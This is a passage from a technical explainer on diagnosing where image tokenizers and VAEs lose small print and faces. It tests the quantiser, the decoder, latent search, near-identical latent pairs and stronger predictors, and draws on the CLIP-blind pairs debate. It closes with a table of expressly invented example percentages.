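A discrete tokenizer can also lose detail when it quantises the latent. Yue and colleagues write z = E(x) for the latent before quantisation, ẑ = Q(z) for the quantised latent, and D(ẑ) for the reconstruction. In their tokenizer, InsightTok, each cell holds 256 continuous numbers before quantisation and one of 16,384 possible entries, or 14 bits, afterwards.

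To test this step, the team can bypass the quantiser and compare D(z) with D(ẑ). This test is a natural application of known methods, but it isn't established. If the print is legible in D(z) but not in D(ẑ), the quantiser removed it. If it's illegible in both, the result is harder to interpret, because the decoder received only codebook entries during training and may handle other inputs badly. Training a copy of the decoder on z, with the encoder frozen, would make the comparison fairer.

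Even the fairer version shows only what the quantiser removes from this encoder's output. Training usually includes a penalty on the squared distance between z and ẑ, which pushes the encoder towards outputs that the codebook can represent. An encoder trained without a quantiser might keep strokes that this one already drops.

Retraining with a larger codebook avoids the problem. When Yue and colleagues quadrupled the number of entries, which adds 2 bits per cell, overall word accuracy rose from 30.9% to 35.5% with the usual losses, so the codebook was limiting accuracy. Their text and face losses produced a far larger gain, which shows that the training losses limited accuracy more.

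The encoder of a standard VAE outputs a mean and a spread for every latent number, and the latent is often sampled at random from that distribution. Decoding the means instead of a sample shows whether the sampling blurred the print.

### Retraining only the decoder

The next step is to freeze the encoder, and the quantiser if there is one, and train a better decoder on the same latents. The new decoder could be larger, or have a training loss that rewards correct letters. Its training set must exclude the test posters.

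If the new decoder restores words from the original poster, that is evidence that the latent kept them. The evidence is weak for a familiar phrase like "no refunds", because a decoder that has learned what posters usually say might produce it from a few surviving strokes. A random booking code is much better evidence. With 36 possible letters and digits for each character, the chance of guessing a six-character code is about 1 in 2.2 billion.

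The garbled poster also needs checking, because the new decoder may turn its meaningless strokes into crisp letters. For a small face, the equivalent check is whether the reconstruction shows the same person as the original.

Yue and colleagues ran this test on a smaller tokenizer. They added their text and face losses once while training only the decoder and once while training the whole tokenizer.

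| Training | All words | Normalised edit distance score | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual losses | 23.5% | 43.6% | 0.27 |
| Text and face losses, decoder only | 24.2% | 43.9% | 0.28 |
| Text and face losses, whole tokenizer | 40.6% | 59.7% | 0.35 |

Training only the decoder produced less than 4% of the gain in word accuracy. Yue and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from better latents. That is the most plausible explanation, although a much larger decoder might have recovered more from the old latents. The improved tokenizer's latents are no larger than the old tokenizer's, so lack of space alone doesn't explain the old tokenizer's low score.

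The same approach worked better for Qwen-Image, possibly because a VAE's continuous latents hold more unused detail than a discrete tokenizer's tokens.

Stability AI had earlier improved Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning only the decoder of its original VAE, so that existing generators could keep using the same latents (*Improved Autoencoders*). On 5,000 photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, one version improved rFID from 4.99 to 4.42 and PSNR from 23.4 to 23.8 decibels. Another, trained with more emphasis on pixel error, reached an rFID of 4.70 and a PSNR of 24.5 decibels, or about 22% less squared error than the original. Both versions improved realism (rFID) as well as fidelity (PSNR), so the old decoder had probably left some information in the latents unused. Neither measure shows whether that information included small print.

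OpenAI's *Consistency Decoder* is another replacement decoder for Stable Diffusion's VAEs. It is a generative model related to diffusion models, so it can produce sharp detail that the latent doesn't contain. OpenAI illustrates it with example pictures, but to tell recovered detail from invented detail, we'd need to count how often words and faces match the originals over many images.

Sharpness is a particularly poor guide with diffusion decoders. Khungurn and colleagues decoded the same codes of tiny photographs with 10, 50 and 1,000 sampling steps. The 1,000-step reconstructions were the sharpest as measured by rFID, but they matched their originals less well on LPIPS than the 50-step ones did. The codes hadn't changed, so the extra texture contained no extra information about the originals. PSNR and SSIM can mislead in the opposite direction because, as Khungurn and colleagues point out,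 they score blurry images higher.

If a decoder uses random noise, the team can decode one latent ten times with different noise. If the booking code changes each time, the decoder isn't getting it from the latent. If the code is wrong in the same way each time, the decoder is consistently producing the same error. Only a stable code that matches the original shows that the latent kept it.

### Searching for a better latent

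Instead of replacing the decoder, the team can keep it and look for a latent that works better than the one the encoder produced:

z* = the latent z that minimises the distance between D(z) and the original x.

The search starts from the encoder's own latent, E(x), and adjusts its numbers step by step to reduce the error in the print.

If D(z*) shows the ticket conditions and D(E(x)) doesn't, the latent can hold the print and the decoder can render it, but the encoder produced a worse latent than it could have. This doesn't help the existing reward model, which still receives E(x), but it suggests a smaller repair, which is to retrain the encoder alone with the decoder frozen. The team might then be able to keep the generator.

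If the search fails, either the decoder can't render the print from any latent, the latent is too small, or the search got stuck. To test the search, the team decodes any latent z₀ and uses the resulting picture as the target. Since z₀ reproduces this picture exactly, a search that starts elsewhere and can't get close to the picture is too weak for its failure on the print to be evidence about the decoder or the latent's size.

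The search can also succeed for the wrong reasons. With 262,144 numbers to adjust, it may find a latent that works only at very high numerical precision, so the result counts only if the print is still legible after the team rounds the latent to its normal precision and adds a little noise. A search that maximises a text recogniser's score may produce patterns that only that recogniser identifies as letters. It's safer to minimise pixel error in the strip of print and check the result with people or another recogniser.

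With a diffusion decoder, the search must not change the starting noise, because the noise map can hold information that the code lacks. For the same reason, Khungurn and colleagues prefer codes that can reconstruct a picture faithfully without noise computed for that picture.

Discrete tokens can't change gradually, but the team can try all 16,384 codebook entries in one cell, keep the best, and move on to the next cell. For a line of print that covers 40 cells, one pass takes 655,360 decodings, which is feasible if each covers only a small crop. However, this method can miss improvements that require changing several cells together.

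### Pairs with nearly identical latents

Retraining and searching start from a known failure. The team can also look for new encoder failures by trying to find two pictures that people judge differently but whose latents are almost the same.

If the two pictures have identical latents, which happens most easily with discrete tokens, the loss is certain, because no reward model that reads only the latents can score the pictures differently. One such pair may matter little in practice, so the team should also report how often they occur.

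Latents that are merely close don't prove a loss, because a predictor may still be able to use the small difference. Researchers often measure closeness by cosine similarity, which makes differences look smaller than they are. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the distance between them is

√(2(1 − c)).

At a similarity of 0.99, the vectors are still 0.14 apart, or 14% of their length. At 0.95, they are 0.32 apart.

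A component that all pictures share makes the similarity even less informative. Suppose every vector is the sum of a common part of length 10 and a perpendicular individual part of length 1. Two pictures with opposite individual parts then have a similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, but a linear probe that uses only the individual parts can separate them easily.

Many tiny differences can also add up. Suppose the print affects 400 latent numbers (25 cells with 16 channels each), and each differs between the two posters by a tenth of the standard deviation of the VAE's noise. An ideal observer who knows both posters could use any one of these numbers to tell which poster had produced the latent 52% of the time. With all 400, the observer's sensitivity d' would be √(400 × 0.1²) = 2, and the observer would be right 84% of the time.

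Near-identical latents make preferences harder for a reward model to learn. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference requires a score difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. If the latents are only 0.01 apart, the score has to change by about 220 per unit of distance. Neural networks don't easily learn functions that steep from a limited number of choices, so the reward model may fail to learn the preference even though the latents contain the necessary information.

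Finding such pairs takes many comparisons, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures. A collection of 100,000 posters gives about 5 billion pairs. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) reports an earlier search of this kind on 616,767 image captions. It collected 2,131,440 pairs that an encoder wrongly treated as similar, about 11 per million possible pairs.

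### CLIP-blind pairs and the reply to them

The best-known search of this kind on images examined CLIP, whose embeddings are trained to match pictures with captions. Because these embeddings aren't the compressed latents of an image generator, the dispute that followed is mainly useful for learning how to interpret near-identical representations.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network that learns from pictures without text. They used these "CLIP-blind pairs" to build a benchmark of 150 pairs with 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model scored a point only if it answered both questions about a pair correctly, which happens 25% of the time by guessing. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V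 and Gemini scored above 25%.

Tong and colleagues then sorted the questions into nine types, including orientation, counting and text. Two models that use CLIP's encoder, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to do badly on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. They concluded that the encoder could be a bottleneck for such models. But a correlation over nine types is weak evidence of a cause, and the same pattern would appear if some details were in the encoder's output but hard to extract.

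Li, Koh and Du tested that possibility in a reply first released as *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* and later revised as *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024). They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which passes the output of the same frozen encoder to a language model. Much of their evidence comes from What'sUp, a benchmark of photographs that differ only in where the objects are. Kamath, Hessel and Chang introduced it in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* People get 99% right on that paper's benchmarks.

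When two photographs differed only in left versus right, their CLIP embeddings had an average similarity above 0.99. In one subset, CLIP matched both photographs to the correct captions in 1.9% of pairs, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it nearly always picked the same caption for both. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder, matched both correctly in 93.2% of the pairs, so the encoder had kept the difference.

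CLIP's similarity score uses one summary vector per picture, while LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 vectors for separate patches. Li and colleagues trained two further versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the same lighter method. The version with all the patch vectors got 68.9% of the left-right pairs right, and the version with only the summary vector got 8.7%. The usable information was in the patch vectors, which Tong and colleagues hadn't compared, so the experiments don't show that LLaVA-1.5 extracted the difference from two almost identical embeddings.

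The reply doesn't rule out losses in the encoder either. When the pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?* were rewritten as a caption-matching task, CLIP got 14.0% right, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0%, and the best of the three models with the same encoder got 50.0%. For the other half of the pairs, the detail may be missing from the encoder's output or present in a form that none of these models can use.

Later work also warns against relying on similarity. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that embeddings mix components relevant to a task with irrelevant ones, so two pictures with opposite labels can have similar embeddings if they share enough else. It recommends looking for the directions that matter to the task. The benchmark in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) contains picture pairs that differ in one important detail but have an average CLIP similarity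 of 0.95. People in a human study reliably noticed the difference.

Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, studied orientation, one of the nine types. They rotated pictures or objects in steps of one degree and trained linear regressions to predict the angle from the encoder's full output. The average error was below 3 degrees for all three encoders they tested, including CLIP's, even though the complete models failed at the task. The information about the angle was spread over tens of thousands of numbers in the encoder's output.

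They trained a separate regression for each base picture and tested it on other angles of the same picture. With 80% of the angles in the training set, nearly every test picture is one degree away from a training picture, and copying that picture's angle would give an error of about one degree. The experiment shows that the encoder's output changes measurably with the angle, but not that a single predictor could recover the angle from any picture, as a question-answering model or a reward model has to.

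For the posters, the comparison should cover everything the reward model receives, not just an average over the latent grid. DINOv2 is a poor reference for finding pairs if it receives posters so small that the print has vanished. A text recogniser at full resolution would be better, since it can pick out posters that have similar latents but different text.

### A stronger predictor on the same latents

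If a stronger predictor succeeds on latents where the reward model failed, the encoder had kept the difference that people's preferences depend on. The DiT-Reward experiments showed how much accuracy can change with the backbone while the latents stay the same. The CLIP experiments suggest which changes to try first.

More training data alone did not improve CLIP's accuracy on the left-right pairs. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on LLaVA-1.5's training data with the image encoder frozen, it still answered 1.9% of them correctly. Adding captions with "left" and "right" swapped lowered this to 1.0%. Using the patch vectors with information about their positions raised it to 22.3%, which is still no better than guessing.

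Including the question in the model's instruction made the biggest difference. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that, like CLIP, compares one vector for the picture with one for the caption. It got 95.1% of the left-right pairs right when the instruction included the question, and none when it didn't. A reward model usually receives only the prompt, and "a poster for a jazz concert" doesn't mention the ticket conditions. Before concluding that the encoder lost the information, it makes sense to try a predictor that keeps the positions separate and to train it specifically on legibility.

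It also helps to train a strong pixel-based predictor on the reconstructions. A decoder without random noise computes the reconstruction from the latent alone, so any information this predictor uses about the input must have been in the latent. Suppose the raw-input predictor is right on 90% of the edited pairs, the latent predictor on 52%, and the predictor trained on reconstructions on 80%. Then at least 28 points of the 38-point gap between the raw-input and latent predictors arise because the latent predictor fails to use information in the latent. The remaining 10 could be due to the encoder, the decoder or the predictors.

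A failure on the reconstructions is less informative, because the decoder may not have rendered the difference. The test therefore works best with the new decoder, once the team has checked that it restores real detail.

### Pairs on which the predictors disagree

All these tests check for a detail the team already has in mind. To find details that nobody has thought of, the team can inspect the pairs in ordinary preference data on which the raw-input predictor and the latent predictor disagree. The procedure below also applies known methods.

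Suppose that, out of 10,000 test pairs, only the raw-input predictor is right on 900 and only the latent predictor is right on 800. Their accuracies differ by just 1 percentage point, but the 1,700 disagreements may still have a pattern. Reviewers look at 200 random pairs from each group, without knowing which group each pair is from, and note what seems to have decided the human choice. If they name small print in 60 of the raw-input group's pairs and 10 of the latent group's, this suggests about 270 such pairs among the 900 and 40 among the 800. The raw-input predictor's lead of 230 pairs on small print is larger than its overall lead of 100, so the latent predictor must be doing better on something else.

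The reviewers need the latent group for comparison. If they looked only at pairs that the raw-input predictor got right, they could find small print in many of them just because posters are common in the dataset. A second raw-input predictor, trained from different random starting weights, provides another control. If it disagrees with the first as often as the latent predictor does, and on the same kinds of pairs, the latent predictor's disagreements probably also come from ordinary variation between training runs.

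A language model can help with sorting. Tong and colleagues gave GPT-4 their questions and answer options, and it grouped them into the nine types. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* also uses a language model to write new examples of each type of failure. An image-editing model could produce new pairs of pictures in the same way.

Those new pairs are necessary because the original disagreements can't confirm a pattern that reviewers found in them. If the reviewers notice that many of the 900 pairs depend on jewellery, the team should make and check new pairs for jewellery, as in the earlier design for hands, and run both predictors on them. If the gap reappears, the team can run the decoder, encoder and predictor tests for jewellery.

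### Which results support which cause

The table applies the tests to the 200 poster pairs, using invented percentages. Each percentage is the share of pairs in which raters, or a predictor where the table names one, pick the legible poster. Guessing would give 50%.

| Results | Cause they support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Originals 95%, resized copies 55% | Resizing, before the encoder receives the poster | Whether the encoder would keep the print at full size |
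| Decoded without quantisation 90%, with quantisation 52% | The quantiser | Whether a larger codebook or different training losses would be enough |
| Old decoder 52%, new decoder on the same latents 92%, and booking codes match the originals | The old decoder | Whether the reward model can use the detail too |
| New decoder 53%, with crisp but wrong letters on both posters | Probably the encoder, with the new decoder inventing the letters | Whether a stronger decoder or predictor could still find the difference |
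| Old decoder with the encoder's latents 52%, with latents from the search 91% | The encoder, which produces worse latents than the decoder could use | Whether the encoder's latents hold the print in a form this decoder doesn't render |
| Search 54%, although it passes its control; encoder and decoder retrained together at the same latent size 90% | Probably the old decoder; the size of the latent is not the limit | Whether the old encoder's latents also lack the print |
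| Encoder and decoder retrained together 55%, with four times as many channels 90% | The size of the latent | Whether better training losses could make the smaller latent sufficient |
| Exactly the same latents for both posters in 150 pairs | The encoder or quantiser, with certainty for these pairs | How often such pairs occur in real use |
| Reward model on latents 51%, stronger predictor on the same latents 90% | The reward model | Whether it needs more data, a different design or a reason to examine the print |
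| Raw-input predictor 94%, every predictor on latents and every new decoder at most 55% | Most plausibly the encoder | Whether a method that nobody has tried would succeed |
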